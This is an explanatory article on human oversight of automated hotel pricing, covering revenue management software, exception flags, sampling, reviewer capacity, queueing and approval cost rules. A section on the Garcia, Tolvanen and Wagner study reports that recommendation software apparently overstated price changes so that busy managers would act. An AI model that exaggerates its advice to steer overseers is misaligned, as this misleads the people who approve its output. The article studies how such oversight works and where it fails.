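# Human oversight of large numbers of automated decisions: exception flags and sampling

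## How automated pricing works and what oversight of it means

Human oversight of automated decisions is the work people do to check, correct and answer for what software decides. It becomes difficult when one system makes far more decisions than the people responsible for it can read. Hotel pricing is a good place to study this problem because the decisions are plain numbers and the hotel learns how each date turned out. Large chains use a revenue management system, software that forecasts demand for hotel rooms and recommends or sets their prices. Each decision is the price of one room type at one hotel for one arrival date. A chain of 500 hotels with six room types each, selling a year ahead, has more than a million of these decisions open at once.

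### How a price is made

*Pricing with Precision* (2025), an article in Owner magazine for owners of IHG-branded hotels such as Holiday Inn and InterContinental, describes N2Pricing, the system IHG now uses, made by the Atlanta firm Revenue Analytics. The system takes in the hotel's own reservations, competitors' prices and wider market data, and forecasts demand for each room type. Another model estimates how strongly that demand reacts to price. Dax Cross, the firm's founder, gives the example of a hotel undercut by a local competitor. The model classes the hotel as highly price-sensitive if it then loses a lot of bookings, and as insensitive if bookings hold up.

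The optimiser, the next part of the software, searches for the best price given the forecast and the rooms left. In an invented example, a hotel has 40 standard rooms left for a Saturday in May, and the forecast is for 50 more requests at $150, 38 at $180 and 28 at $210. At $150 the hotel sells out, turns ten guests away and takes $6,000. At $180 it takes $6,840 with two rooms empty, and at $210 it takes $5,880. The optimiser therefore proposes $180. A working system has a harder problem because it must also consider length of stay. The last room on Saturday may earn more from a guest who wants three nights than from a guest who wants one. N2Pricing can hold that room back by setting a minimum length of stay. According to Cross, it maximises profit, whereas many rival systems maximise revenue.

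Business rules then limit the result. A hotel may set a minimum price, fix the price gap between a standard room and a suite, or cap the size of a single change. With a 10% cap and a current price of $150, the Saturday room can rise only to $165. The system sends the final price to the channels where guests book, such as the chain's website and online travel agents.

People can intervene at several points along this path. An override is a person's change to what the system forecast, recommended or decided. Koupriouchina (2019), in *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management*, a doctoral thesis on hotel forecasting, describes the typical override as a manager changing some of the forecasting module's numbers before the optimiser uses them. A manager who raises the demand forecast for a Saturday may therefore change every price the optimiser derives from it, rather than the single price that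 a direct price override would change.

### Why the price keeps changing

The system repeats the calculation many times before the guest arrives. If a tour group cancels and 30 of those Saturday rooms return to sale, the same forecast yields $7,500 at $150 and still $6,840 at $180, so the lower price is now better. Any booking, cancellation or move by a competitor can change which price is better.

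Revenue Analytics said in February 2026 that Climber, its product for independent hotels and regional chains, updates rates up to six or twelve times a day, depending on the version. Owner magazine reports that N2Pricing makes roughly 5,000 rate changes per hotel per day. Cross's example of a fairly simple hotel has ten room types and ten rate plans (the terms on which a room sells, such as a non-refundable discount) over 365 dates, which makes 36,500 open prices. At 5,000 changes a day, each price would change about once a week on average, or about fifty times in the year it is on sale. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two figures may describe different hotels.

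Research systems work on the same principle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trial at China Lodging Group, a hotel company, in which the software used daily updates to rebuild its pricing policy for each date of stay. This let the policy follow shifts in demand that a plan fixed ninety days ahead could not. The method is mathematically guaranteed to settle on a stable answer only when demand is stable, so the designers had to give up that guarantee.

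Constant recalculation makes prices difficult to review. A price may be replaced before its review ends, but a wrong forecast or setting remains in place and produces the next wrong price.

### From airline seats to 6,800 hotels

Airlines came first. Robert Cross, who led the work at Delta Air Lines in the early 1980s, recalls in Revenue Analytics' *Revenue Managers* that 50 analysts had to divide the seats on 550,000 future flights, about 11,000 flights each, among a dozen fares, largely by experience and gut feeling. His team built a program he calls a "smart filter". Each night it went through all 550,000 flights and ranked the ones that needed an analyst's attention the next day, but the analysts still made the decisions.

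Marriott brought the method to hotels. According to Koupriouchina, in the mid-1980s it developed an automated system that produced daily demand forecasts and availability recommendations for each of its 160,000 rooms. Revenue Analytics' *Revenue Management* retells a test at the Munich Marriott during Oktoberfest, when hotels generally raised their rates and closed all discounts. The system recommended keeping some discounts open for guests whose stay included the quieter nights before and after the peak. The average rate fell 11.7%, occupancy rose more than 20% and revenue rose 12.3%. A test at one hotel during one festival proves little about the method, and the account comes from a firm that sells it. But the test does show why review is hard, since an experienced manager might well have rejected those discounts as mistakes.

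Systems of that generation mostly controlled how many rooms were available at prices that people had already set. Carlson Hotels was among the chains that switched to optimising the price itself, which its chief information officer described to Breaking Travel News as "a completely different strategy". Its system, Stay Night Automated Pricing, began in 2007 with demand forecasts across 600 US hotels and covered all the group's North American hotels by March 2011. *Carlson Rezidor Hotel Group Maximizes Revenue Through Improved Demand Management* reports that compliant hotels improved their revenue by 2–4% over noncompliant ones. This is weaker evidence for the software than it looks, because hotels that diligently follow its recommendations may also be better run in other ways.

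IHG did the same on a larger scale. *Retail Price Optimization at InterContinental Hotels Group* (2011) reports that its price optimisation module was in 2,077 hotels, with a revenue gain of 2.7% and $145 million in additional revenue to date. Koushik, Higbie and Eister (2012), in the journal paper of the same title, expected the module to bring in about $400 million a year once every IHG hotel had it. Two of the three worked for IHG and the third for Revenue Analytics, which had helped to build the module, so these figures come from its builders. Robert Cross's essay presents the forecast of $400 million a year as money the system had already earned for IHG hotels during the 2008–2009 recession.

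N2Pricing has since taken over. IHG began activating it in North American hotels in March 2024, and IHG's *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2025* reports that the rollout is complete across 6,800 eligible hotels, out of just over 6,900 open. The company calls the early revenue gains "encouraging" but gives no figure. Automation on this scale is now common in the industry. A rival vendor, IDeaS, claims that more than 31,000 properties use its system in *The Revenue Management System Trusted by 31,000+ Properties*. Newer products, such as the one described in Lodging's *Lighthouse Announces Launch of Revenue Agent* (2026), add AI agents that scan the market and propose actions.

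### What people can do with such a system

Under prior approval, an automated price takes effect only after a person accepts it. Under later review, it takes effect at once, and a person may examine and reverse it afterwards. IDeaS's *Decisions vs. Recommendations* makes a similar distinction between systems that issue recommendations, which a user must review, approve and upload, and systems that send their decisions straight to the selling systems. Prior approval can stop a bad price before any guest sees it, but it also delays good prices, and IDeaS, which sells the automatic kind of system, argues that hotels then react too slowly when the market shifts. Later review avoids the delay, but a reversal helps only with later guests, since earlier ones have already booked at the wrong price.

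Whatever its timing, oversight can also differ in which decisions a person sees. In exception review, people see only the decisions that meet a stated condition, such as a price change of more than 10%. A decision that meets the condition is an exception, and a flag is the automatic mark that sends it to a person. Random sampling picks decisions by chance, with known probabilities, whether or not they look unusual. In supervision of totals, people watch sums and averages, such as a region's occupancy or revenue per available room, and check individual prices only when one of these figures looks wrong.

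Products combine these approaches. N2Pricing lets a hotel set a threshold, such as 5% or 10%, then makes smaller rate changes automatically and presents larger ones for approval, which amounts to prior approval for exceptions. IDeaS's system applies all its changes and directs users to those that may need action or carry the most revenue, which is later review of exceptions. In Hospitality Net's *How Automations Helps Revenue Teams Manage By Exception*, the vendor Duetto recommends leaving ordinary Tuesdays to the software so that managers can concentrate on their highest-demand days.

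Depending on the vendor, an "exception" can mean a large change, a large sum of money or an important date. None of these is the same as a price that is likely to be wrong. A flag also differs from a business rule, although both may use the same number. A rule that caps changes at 10% alters the price without notifying anyone, while a flag at 10% leaves the calculated price as it is and marks it for someone to review.

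### Taylor's exception principle

Managing by exception is much older than pricing software. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1903) called it the "exception principle" in *Shop Management*, his book on running factories. In the 1911 edition, the passage begins with the manager of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports. He thinks he should initial or stamp each one, and he feels that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor wanted the manager to receive only condensed reports that cover every element of the management and compare results with earlier ones. An assistant first goes over these reports carefully and points out the exceptions to past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then get a full view of progress in a few minutes, which leaves him time to consider broader policy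 and study the character and fitness of the important men under him.

Vendors of pricing software promise almost exactly this, including the time for strategy. Taylor, however, relied on a human assistant, who he assumes can tell which departures from the average deserve attention. An assistant who knows the shop can also raise problems that no standard covers, such as a figure that looks too regular or a machine that is reported as running faster than it should. An automated system uses a written condition instead. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as unusual, and a fault that nobody thought of goes unflagged. The condition may also use the same data as the price. If a competitor's rates are entered incorrectly, a flag that compares the hotel's price with those rates won't be triggered.

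Modern summaries of the principle tend to omit two other parts of it. Taylor's reports covered all the elements of the business, so his manager reviewed totals as well as exceptions. Taylor also wanted the good exceptions pointed out along with the bad. A team that reviews only suspected errors will learn little about where its system does unexpectedly well.

### What oversight is for

The simplest purpose of oversight is to correct single errors, such as a $300 suite listed at $30. Prior approval and well-chosen flags suit this task, but a random sample of a few hundred prices out of a million will almost certainly miss the one wrong price.

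Sampling is better at finding faults in the system itself. A wrong currency setting or a feed of competitors' prices that has stopped updating can make thousands of prices wrong, many by too little to trigger a flag. A reviewer who corrects those prices one at a time doesn't fix the cause. A sample or a regional total can reveal the pattern.

People also add knowledge that the system lacks. Dennis Corrigan, a senior vice president at IHG, told Owner magazine that a high-demand event such as a big concert may not show up in the data right away. IDeaS gives the example of a home team that has just reached the playoffs, and an IHG manager told Hotel Management Network that people will always know about some things before they are in the system. In these cases the price is correct for the data the system had and looks normal, so no flag on prices will send it to anyone for review. Someone who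 knows about the event has to step in unprompted, and is better off changing the forecast than the price, because the system then reprices every room type for that night. IHG plans to feed more data on special events into N2Pricing, which may narrow the gap, but hotel staff will still know about a newly announced concert before the system has the data.

Finally, oversight keeps someone answerable. IHG works largely through franchises, and Hotel Management Network describes each hotel as responsible for its own revenue and profit. The owner therefore bears the result of a price that a vendor's software computed under a system the chain selected. To truly answer for that price, someone at the hotel or the chain needs the authority to change it and enough time to review it. Approval alone is not enough. A revenue manager who accepts several thousand price changes in a morning is like Taylor's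 manager, who stamps his initial on every paper but reads hardly any of them.

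## Count the decisions and the hours available to check them

A hotel chain that wants people to oversee its pricing software should start by working out how many prices they can check. The example from here on is an invented chain of 500 hotels. Each hotel has six room types priced for 365 arrival dates, so the chain has 1,095,000 live prices. If each price changes once a week on average, about 156,000 change each day. The chain has 25 revenue analysts on duty each day, and each has six hours for review after meetings and calls with hotels.

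Together the analysts have 540,000 seconds a day, which is 0.49 seconds for each live price, or about 3.5 seconds for each price that changed. An analyst could barely read a price in that time and could not judge it.

A proper review takes longer, because the analyst has to look at the forecast, the bookings so far, competitors' prices and any local events to decide whether $180 is right for a Saturday in May. At two minutes a review, the team can examine 4,500 prices a day, which is 0.4% of live prices or 2.9% of the day's changes. Each hotel gets nine reviews a day for its 2,190 live prices. The chain would need about 870 analysts to review every change, and about 6,100 to review every live price daily.

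The two minutes is a guess, and a chain should replace it with a measurement, for instance by timing a few dozen reviews in which the analyst writes down a reason for the verdict. But the team can't review most changes at any plausible speed. It covers 11.5% of them at 30 seconds a review and 0.6% at ten minutes. If the analysts take weekends off while the software keeps running, coverage at two minutes a review drops from 2.9% to about 2%.

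The choice of what to count matters more. The prices of a hotel's six room types for one night are based on much the same information about demand. An analyst who reviews a hotel's forecasts for each night together, instead of its six prices separately, has 182,500 items to check rather than 1,095,000. If each review still takes two minutes, the team can cover 2.5% of them a day instead of 0.4%. But this analyst will miss an error in a single price, such as the $300 suite listed at $30.

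Real workloads can be much heavier than the example chain's. Revenue Analytics' *Improve RevPAR, automate decisions, and scale smarter with AI-Powered Revenue Management*, an undated product page, advertises the same 5,000 price changes per hotel per day that Owner magazine reported, and an average of 27 hotels per user. That works out to 135,000 changes per user per day, or 0.16 seconds each in a six-hour day, compared with about 6,300 daily changes for an analyst who looks after 20 hotels at the example chain. The vendor's two figures may come from different customers, and the 5,000 probably counts each rate plan separately. Still, the firm presents both figures as selling points, which it could not do if users were supposed to read the changes.

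### When the work exceeds the hours

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, shows that a team can properly review everything only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs for each, and C is the reviewer time available. For the example chain's daily changes, V × L is about 313,000 minutes and C is 9,000. Dividing C by V × L gives the share the team can cover, again 2.9%.

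When reviewers have more work than time, they either leave some items unread or read each one less carefully. Naito cites research that found the second effect among patent examiners. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. So a team under pressure may report that it has reviewed everything while its reviews get steadily more lenient.

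The shortfall can also lead the organisation to underestimate its errors. Suppose 1% of the example chain's daily changes are wrong, about 1,560 prices. Analysts who check 4,500 changes at random and never miss a mistake will find about 45 of them. The other 1,500 or so will take effect unnoticed. A manager who judges the software by the number of errors found, without scaling that number up to all the day's changes, will think the software is far more accurate than it is.

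Naito also calculates the effect of a growing caseload. Suppose the chain's flags send analysts 2,250 cases a day, half of what they can handle, and the caseload rises by 30% a year. The team reaches its limit after 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more than doubling the team to 50 analysts, which adds only another 2.6 years because the caseload keeps compounding.

Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and wrote it for patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much work people submit. A hotel chain has more control because it can set its software to reprice less often or to ignore changes of a dollar or two, though it then responds more slowly to the market.

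### Why waiting times climb near full capacity

Even a team with enough hours on average can fall behind, because cases don't arrive evenly. An analyst who has nothing to review at ten in the morning can't use that time on cases that will arrive at three. Utilisation, the number of incoming cases divided by the number the team can handle, is the measure to watch. As it approaches 100%, the team has less spare time to catch up.

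Suppose bad weather hits several cities and sends the example chain's analysts 4,500 extra cases in one day, as many as they can check in a full day. At 50% utilisation, they have spare capacity for 2,250 extra cases a day and catch up in two days. At 90%, they have spare capacity for 450 a day and need ten days.

| Utilisation | Usual cases per day | Spare capacity per day | Days to clear 4,500 extra cases | Average wait with one reviewer |
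|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 3,600 | 900 | 5 | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 4,050 | 450 | 10 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 4,275 | 225 | 20 | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 4,455 | 45 | 100 | 198 minutes |

The last column shows how ordinary variation alone creates a queue. It comes from the simplest model in queueing theory, with one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary randomly around an average of two minutes. The long-run average wait before a review begins is 2 × ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is utilisation and 1 − ρ is spare capacity. Going from 90% to 99% utilisation adds 10% to the work but cuts spare capacity by 90%, so the average wait becomes eleven times as long.

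Sharing one queue shortens the waits. If any of the 25 analysts can take the next case, the same model gives an average wait of less than half a minute at 90% and about seven and a half minutes at 99%. But analysts then often judge hotels they don't know. If each analyst keeps to their own 20 hotels, the waits in the table apply.

A wait of a few minutes does little harm when a price changes once a week. The main danger is bursts, which the formula understates because it is based on cases arriving independently. In hotel pricing, a storm or cancelled conference can trigger flags at dozens of hotels within an hour. After a ten-day delay, the software will have replaced many of the prices in the queue.

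Above 100% of capacity, the wait keeps growing. If the team receives 5,000 flagged cases a day, the backlog grows by 500 every day and passes 10,000 within a month. The example chain should therefore plan for fewer than 4,500 cases a day. Even at 3,600, the team would need a working week to recover from the storm.

### Nine hotels where managers had to accept each price

These calculations of how much people could review don't show what people do when there is too much. The best evidence from hotels comes from *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, a working paper by the economists Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023). Garcia and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Management Science* in January 2026. They obtained about 14 months of records from a European firm that sells price recommendations to independent hotels. The data cover nine hotels, eight at resorts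 and one in a city, and include about 5.9 million daily observations of prices and recommendations and about 60,000 bookings.

The firm's software recommended a price for each room type and arrival date. A manager who logged in saw the recommendation next to the current price. The manager could accept a set of recommendations with one click, or open another screen and type in different prices. If the manager did nothing, the current price stayed the same.

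The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once every seven days, but managers changed the price only about once every 35. They were more likely to act when the proposed change was larger. The chance that a manager changed the price on a given day was under 1% if the recommendation hadn't moved since the last update, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. On any given day, managers still didn't act on most large changes.

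When managers did update a price, they usually adopted the software's recommendation. In the main sample, 84% of updates matched the recommendation exactly, and 95% did when the recommendation had changed by more than 10%. That sample includes only cases where the earlier price had matched the recommendation, so it leaves out many prices that managers had already set differently. In the full data, the shares are lower, at 66.5% overall and 86% for large changes.

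This pattern is the opposite of what one might expect, which is that managers would accept small changes and examine large ones closely. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated advice too readily, could explain some of the copying, but Garcia and colleagues point instead to the managers' workload. In an earlier paper on the same hotels, *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner calculate that a manager at the median hotel would have to enter 300 prices to update every price for the next two months by hand. At two minutes each, that would take ten hours, at hotels with only about 50 rooms.

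The managers looked for shortcuts. They often accepted every recommendation for one room type for a whole week of arrival dates, and these bulk acceptances make up 52.2% of all their updates. They also did their pricing on certain days. At one hotel, 47% of the updates fell on a Tuesday and almost none on a Sunday, although demand for rooms doesn't depend on the manager's schedule. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a short University of Salzburg summary of the later study, attributes the managers' difficulty to the "sheer volume" of recommendations.

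### Why the software gains by exaggerating

To explain this behaviour, Garcia and colleagues built a model in which attention has a cost. Everything in it is a percentage change since the last update. The ideal change, p*, has three parts:

p* = x + y + z

The software works out x from its data. The manager gets y by briefly considering the price, for example by remembering that the hotel's chef is on leave, but needs real thought to find z. The loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, (p − p*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

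After seeing the recommendation, the manager can leave the old price alone, which takes no effort. Otherwise, the manager spends attention effort to learn y and can then copy the recommendation. Setting a different price also takes thinking effort to learn z. In the pooled estimates, the thinking effort is about ten times the attention effort, and both rise together on busy days.

This explains why managers copied large changes more often than small ones. On a busy day, a manager ignores a recommendation that has moved by 2%. A 15% move is worth a look even then, but the manager has no time to work out a better number, so accepts the recommendation. Managers look at small changes mainly on quiet days, when they also have time to think.

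It also gives the software's designer a reason to exaggerate. Suppose x is +10%, y is +1% and z is −2%, so the right change is +9%. Leaving the old price alone is off by 9 points, for a squared loss of 81. Copying an honest recommendation of +10% is off by 1 point, for a loss of 1, and copying an exaggerated one of +12% is off by 3, for a loss of 9. Suppose also, using made-up odds, that the manager copies the honest recommendation 10% of the time and the exaggerated one 12% of the time, and otherwise leaves the price alone. The expected loss is 73.0 with the honest figure and 72.4 with the exaggerated one. The designer, who wants the hotel to earn more but doesn't bear the manager's effort, does slightly better by overstating the change.

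As the exaggeration grows, each copied price is further from the right one, and at some point the extra errors cancel the gain from more frequent updates. In the model, managers also learn to expect exaggeration and discount it when they set a price themselves. This fits the data. When managers typed in their own price, a 1% change in the recommendation went with a change of only about 0.72% in the price, while managers who copied the recommendation got the exaggerated number in full. Across the nine hotels combined, recommendations overstated the needed change by an estimated factor of 1.2.

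The researchers inferred the exaggeration, since they had no access to the algorithm. Managers might also hold back from large changes for other reasons, such as caution. But the incentive still matters when designing an approval step. A vendor that wants busy reviewers to act can exaggerate its recommendations, and a reviewer who approves without thinking will approve the exaggerated changes.

### What full delegation might gain

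Under human approval, the nine hotels avoided only 1 to 3% of the mispricing losses they would have suffered if they had never changed their prices, and less than 2% after subtracting the cost of the managers' effort. The researchers used the model to estimate that letting the software set prices itself would avoid 4 to 36% of those losses, depending on the hotel.

About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often. Removing exaggeration from the recommendations accounts for about 10%, and saving managers' effort accounts for the rest. Delegation would do nearly as well even if the recommendations were still exaggerated, so these hotels lose much more from delayed price changes than from exaggeration. The recommendations still did some good, because without them the managers would have avoided at most 0.4% of the losses.

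These are percentages of the losses from mispricing and don't directly measure revenue. A hotel that avoids 36% of its mispricing losses still incurs the other 64%, and the one that avoids 4% is hardly better off than if it had frozen its prices. The remaining losses reflect knowledge that only managers have. The researchers conclude that at three of the hotels, including the one in the city, most of what determines the right price can be discovered only by someone on site. Delegation still does better in the model because managers so rarely used what they could have known.

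### How far the result can be trusted

No hotel in the study switched to automatic pricing. The gain from delegation is a calculation, and a simple one. If the software applies x and ignores y and z, the share of the loss that remains is

(σy² + σz²) / (σx² + σy² + σz²)

where each σ² is the variance of one part of the ideal price change. The share of the loss that delegation removes is therefore the software's share of the total variance. If that share is wrong, so is the estimate of what delegation would gain.

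The working paper gives inconsistent figures for the software's share across all hotels pooled. The text gives less than 20%, but the pooled estimates in the paper's table (0.038 for σx, 0.053 for σy and 0.019 for σz) imply 31%. The text may instead be describing the average of the nine hotels' separate shares, which is about 17%. The range of 4 to 36% comes from the hotel-by-hotel figures and doesn't depend on which pooled number is right. The published article may have corrected the discrepancy, so it is the better source for a single overall figure.

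The researchers' two papers are also hard to reconcile. Garcia and colleagues estimate how guests respond to price by assuming that the software already has all the managers' information about demand, and that differences between the actual and recommended price come mostly from inattention. They note that the vendor trained its clients to report local news about demand. The later paper finds that managers at the same hotels had much valuable information that the software lacked. Some of that information, like the chef's absence, could concern costs or staffing rather than demand. But if the software did have most of the local knowledge, delegating to it would lose less than the later paper estimates.

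The model may also overstate the cost of delay. It gives each hotel a single set of values for the whole booking period, so a neglected price for next winter counts as much as one for next Saturday. Yet most guests at these hotels booked within 30 days of arrival, and managers changed prices more often as the date approached. The earlier paper reports that the median guest could expect a price change every two weeks, considerably more often than every 35 days. The managers seem to have spent their limited time on near-term prices, which applied to most bookings.

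The vendor chose to share the records used in the study, and it benefits from a result in favour of giving its software more authority. The finding that the software's recommendations are exaggerated is less flattering to the vendor, which is some reassurance. The researchers also report that they picked hotels with long experience of the system, so the managers' inaction wasn't due to inexperience with it.

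It is harder to say whether the result carries over to a large chain. The hotels in the study were mostly family-run, and pricing took up a small part of the manager's week. A chain's analysts price rooms for a living, so each review should take them less effort. In a version of the study's model where managers were more often free to think and had most of the information, human approval did better than delegation. But an analyst at the example chain has 20 hotels and therefore 7,200 prices for the next two months, while the median manager in the study had 300. Checking each price once, at two minutes each, would take 40 working days. The analyst also knows much less about each hotel than the family that runs it.

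The study is strong evidence against requiring a person to accept every price, at least where the old price stays in force until someone acts. It is weaker evidence for removing people altogether, because it compared only those two arrangements and did not test a mixed one such as N2Pricing's, in which only changes above a threshold wait for approval.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied how managers at a large fashion retailer responded to price recommendations during sales campaigns. According to Garcia and colleagues' summary, the number of prices a manager had to set was a key influence on how closely they followed the software. If adherence depends on the number of prices, acceptance rates could be a misleading measure of the software's quality, since a hotel chain could change its rate simply by giving each analyst more hotels.

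## Decide which decisions may take effect without a person

Making every price wait for a manager was costly at the nine hotels, but software that can change anything unsupervised will sooner or later make an expensive mistake. A chain can let some decisions take effect at once and hold others for approval. To sort them, it needs to know how much a mistake would cost, whether anyone could undo it, how likely the software is to be wrong and how much the hotel loses by waiting.

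Hotel prices are only partly reversible, because bookings already made at a wrong price usually stand. If a hotel sells one room a week for next August, there is plenty of time to correct the price, but it may sell 40 rooms for tonight before anyone looks at the price.

Uncertainty is a reason to require a person's approval only if the reviewer has information the software lacks. The software has little data on a new hotel's first New Year's Eve, but an analyst who has worked in the same city may know what rooms usually sell for that night. If nobody knows how a new festival will affect demand, requiring approval mostly adds delay.

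Some decisions are both risky and urgent. Suppose an airport closes one evening and stranded passengers start looking for rooms. A hotel's pricing software might raise its rate too far, to €900 a night, but if an analyst has to approve the price first, the passengers will have booked elsewhere by then. A price ceiling works better than an approval step in this case.

| Decision | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of waiting | Sensible arrangement |
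|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday price | Small | Yes, until a guest books | Small, but repeated for every change | Takes effect at once |
| Tonight's price after an airport closure | Moderate | Barely, as rooms sell within hours | High | Takes effect at once, under a ceiling |
| A new hotel's first New Year's Eve, months ahead | Moderate | Mostly | Low | Waits for approval |
| A resort's prices for a whole summer | Large | Only for unsold rooms | Low | Waits for approval |
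| A contract for 80 rooms for a conference | Large | No | Usually low | Waits for approval |

### When prior approval pays

Prior approval pays when

p × r × L > c + d

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, L is the loss avoided by catching it, c is the cost of the review and d is the cost of the delay.

The rule comes from comparing the hotel's expected costs with and without approval. Without approval, the hotel expects to lose p × L. With approval, it expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L to mistakes the reviewer misses, and it pays c + d on every decision. Approval therefore prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, and is worthwhile only if that exceeds c + d. If a later review would correct the price by tomorrow, L includes only the loss until then.

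Suppose software gets 0.5% of ordinary room prices at a European hotel wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, and each catch saves €400 because several guests would otherwise have booked too cheaply. Requiring approval would then save an expected €1.60 per price (0.005 × 0.8 × €400) but cost €2.50, with, say, €1.50 for two minutes of an analyst's time and €1 for the delay. These prices should therefore take effect without approval. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would save only €2.00 per price. For all 156,000 of the example chain's daily changes, approval would cost €390,000 a day and avoid losses of about €250,000.

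Suppose the software proposes new prices for a resort's whole summer. The chance of a serious mistake is 2%, the reviewer again catches 80%, and catching a mistake saves €60,000. The expected benefit of a review is therefore €960. The review costs €150, which covers two hours of an analyst's time and a day's delay, so the new prices should wait for it.

The answer for the summer prices is more secure than the answer for the ordinary price. Approval of the summer prices is worthwhile as long as the chance of a mistake is above about 0.3%, or as long as the reviewer catches at least one mistake in eight, so the chain doesn't need precise estimates. For the ordinary price, the break-even chance of a mistake is about 0.8%, close to the assumed 0.5%, so a chain that has only guessed its error rate could easily get this answer wrong.

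If the true rate were 1%, the benefit would be €3.20 and the rule would favour having analysts approve every ordinary price, but the chain's 25 analysts don't have time to do that. When review capacity is short, c should include both the analyst's wages and the value of the reviews the analyst could have done instead.

The rule also leaves out the cost of good decisions that a reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose the resort's reviewer turns down 5% of sound proposals and each refusal costs €10,000. That adds 0.98 × 0.05 × €10,000, or €490, to the cost of approval. The summer prices should still wait for approval, but the expected gain from waiting falls from €810 to €320. An experienced manager who rejects unfamiliar but correct prices, such as the Oktoberfest discounts in Munich, can cost a hotel more than the software's mistakes.

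### Mistakes that come in groups

The chain should apply the rule once to all the prices that the same mistake would affect, taken together. If the resort has six room types and 92 summer dates, it has 552 prices, and a single wrong forecast could make all of them wrong. One review can catch that mistake. Divided equally, the €60,000 loss is about €109 per price. An analyst who applied the rule to each price separately would get a benefit of €1.74 against a cost of €2.50, and would let all 552 take effect without review.

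Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, develop a related model for AI agents. If mistakes stay separate, their answer is all or nothing: review every action when the expected harm of an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise review none. If mistakes spread, the harm per action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Hotel software might spread a mistake by learning from bookings that guests made at wrong prices. When the harm is less than the cost of review, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

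a = (c − h) / (2βh)

where c is the cost of a review, h is the harm from an isolated action and β measures how strongly mistakes spread. If the result is above 1, every action can go ahead unreviewed.

For an ordinary room price, where c is €2.50 and h is €1.60, the software can set all such prices alone if β is below about 0.28. If β is 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use in their illustrations, the software should set only 19% of them alone. They present the model as conceptual and say nobody has measured its parameters, so a chain can't use it to decide what share of prices the software should set alone. The model does suggest that limiting how far a mistake can spread may do more good than adding reviewers.

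### Limits on what the software may do alone

The simplest limits are a floor and a ceiling. A suite that normally sells for €300 might have a floor of €150 and a ceiling of €600. These limits stop a listing at €30 or €3,000, but they let through €160 on the busiest night of the year and €590 on a Tuesday when the hotel is empty. Seasonal limits catch more mistakes, but someone has to maintain them. A winter ceiling left in place by accident will hold down summer prices.

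The chain must also choose what happens when a calculated price crosses a limit. Keeping the old price and alerting an analyst is safer than using the limit as the price, which many systems do. If the software calculates €30 for a suite with a €150 minimum, that suggests something is broken, and €150 is no more trustworthy. A system that uses the limit would still put the suite on sale at €150, without telling anyone.

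An automatic-acceptance band applies small price changes and holds larger ones for approval. N2Pricing uses a threshold of 5% or 10%, and Garcia and colleagues note that some other pricing firms also offer such a band. A band stops sudden jumps but lets through a series of small mistakes. If the software reprices the €300 suite twelve times a day and cuts the price by 10% each time, the price ends the day at about €85, even though every cut was within a 10% band. The chain can prevent this by measuring the band from the last price a person approved instead of the current price.

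A band also can't catch a price that should have changed but didn't, such as the price for the night of a concert the software doesn't know about.

The larger changes go to people, who may not examine them closely. At the nine hotels, managers copied the recommendation more often when the proposed change was large. This differs from an earlier theoretical model, described by Garcia and colleagues, in which managers concentrate on high-stakes choices and leave the rest to the machine. Copying doesn't prove that managers missed mistakes, since some of the recommendations were no doubt correct. Still, a chain shouldn't assume that r is 0.8 for changes outside its band.

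A limit on total daily movement slows rapid drift. With a cap of 10% a day, the suite's price can fall only to €270 on the first day and to about €177 after five, which gives reviewers some time to catch the error. The cap also slows correct changes. If a concert doubles the right price of a room from €150 to €300, the software takes eight days to reach the new price, and fans may book most of the rooms in the first few hours. An analyst should be able to lift the cap for a particular date.

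None of these limits stops a mistake that makes every price in the chain 5% too low, because each change is small. Only an emergency stop or a check on totals would contain the damage.

### When nobody answers

An approval request needs a deadline and a default for when nobody answers in time. The nine hotels kept the old price, which stops any mistake in an unreviewed new price from taking effect but leaves outdated prices on sale. This default suits dates that are months away and sell slowly.

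The opposite default applies the new price once the deadline passes, so correct changes eventually take effect, but so do mistakes that nobody reviewed. If a quarter of the resort's requests expire this way, the share of mistakes caught falls from 80% to 60% and the expected benefit of approval drops from €960 to €720. Approval is still worthwhile, but the chain's records may show every change as "approved" when nobody looked at a quarter of them. The system should record expired requests separately.

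A compromise is to apply part of the change. If the software proposes a 25% increase and the band is 10%, it could raise the price by 10% straight away and ask a person to approve the rest, which reduces the harm from a wrong proposal but doesn't eliminate it. For expensive decisions, the system can send an unanswered request to a second person before any default applies. Taking the room off sale is the most cautious option, but it is rarely a good one because the hotel earns nothing from an empty room.

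### What European data protection and AI law adds

Some decisions need human involvement regardless of the cost comparison. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

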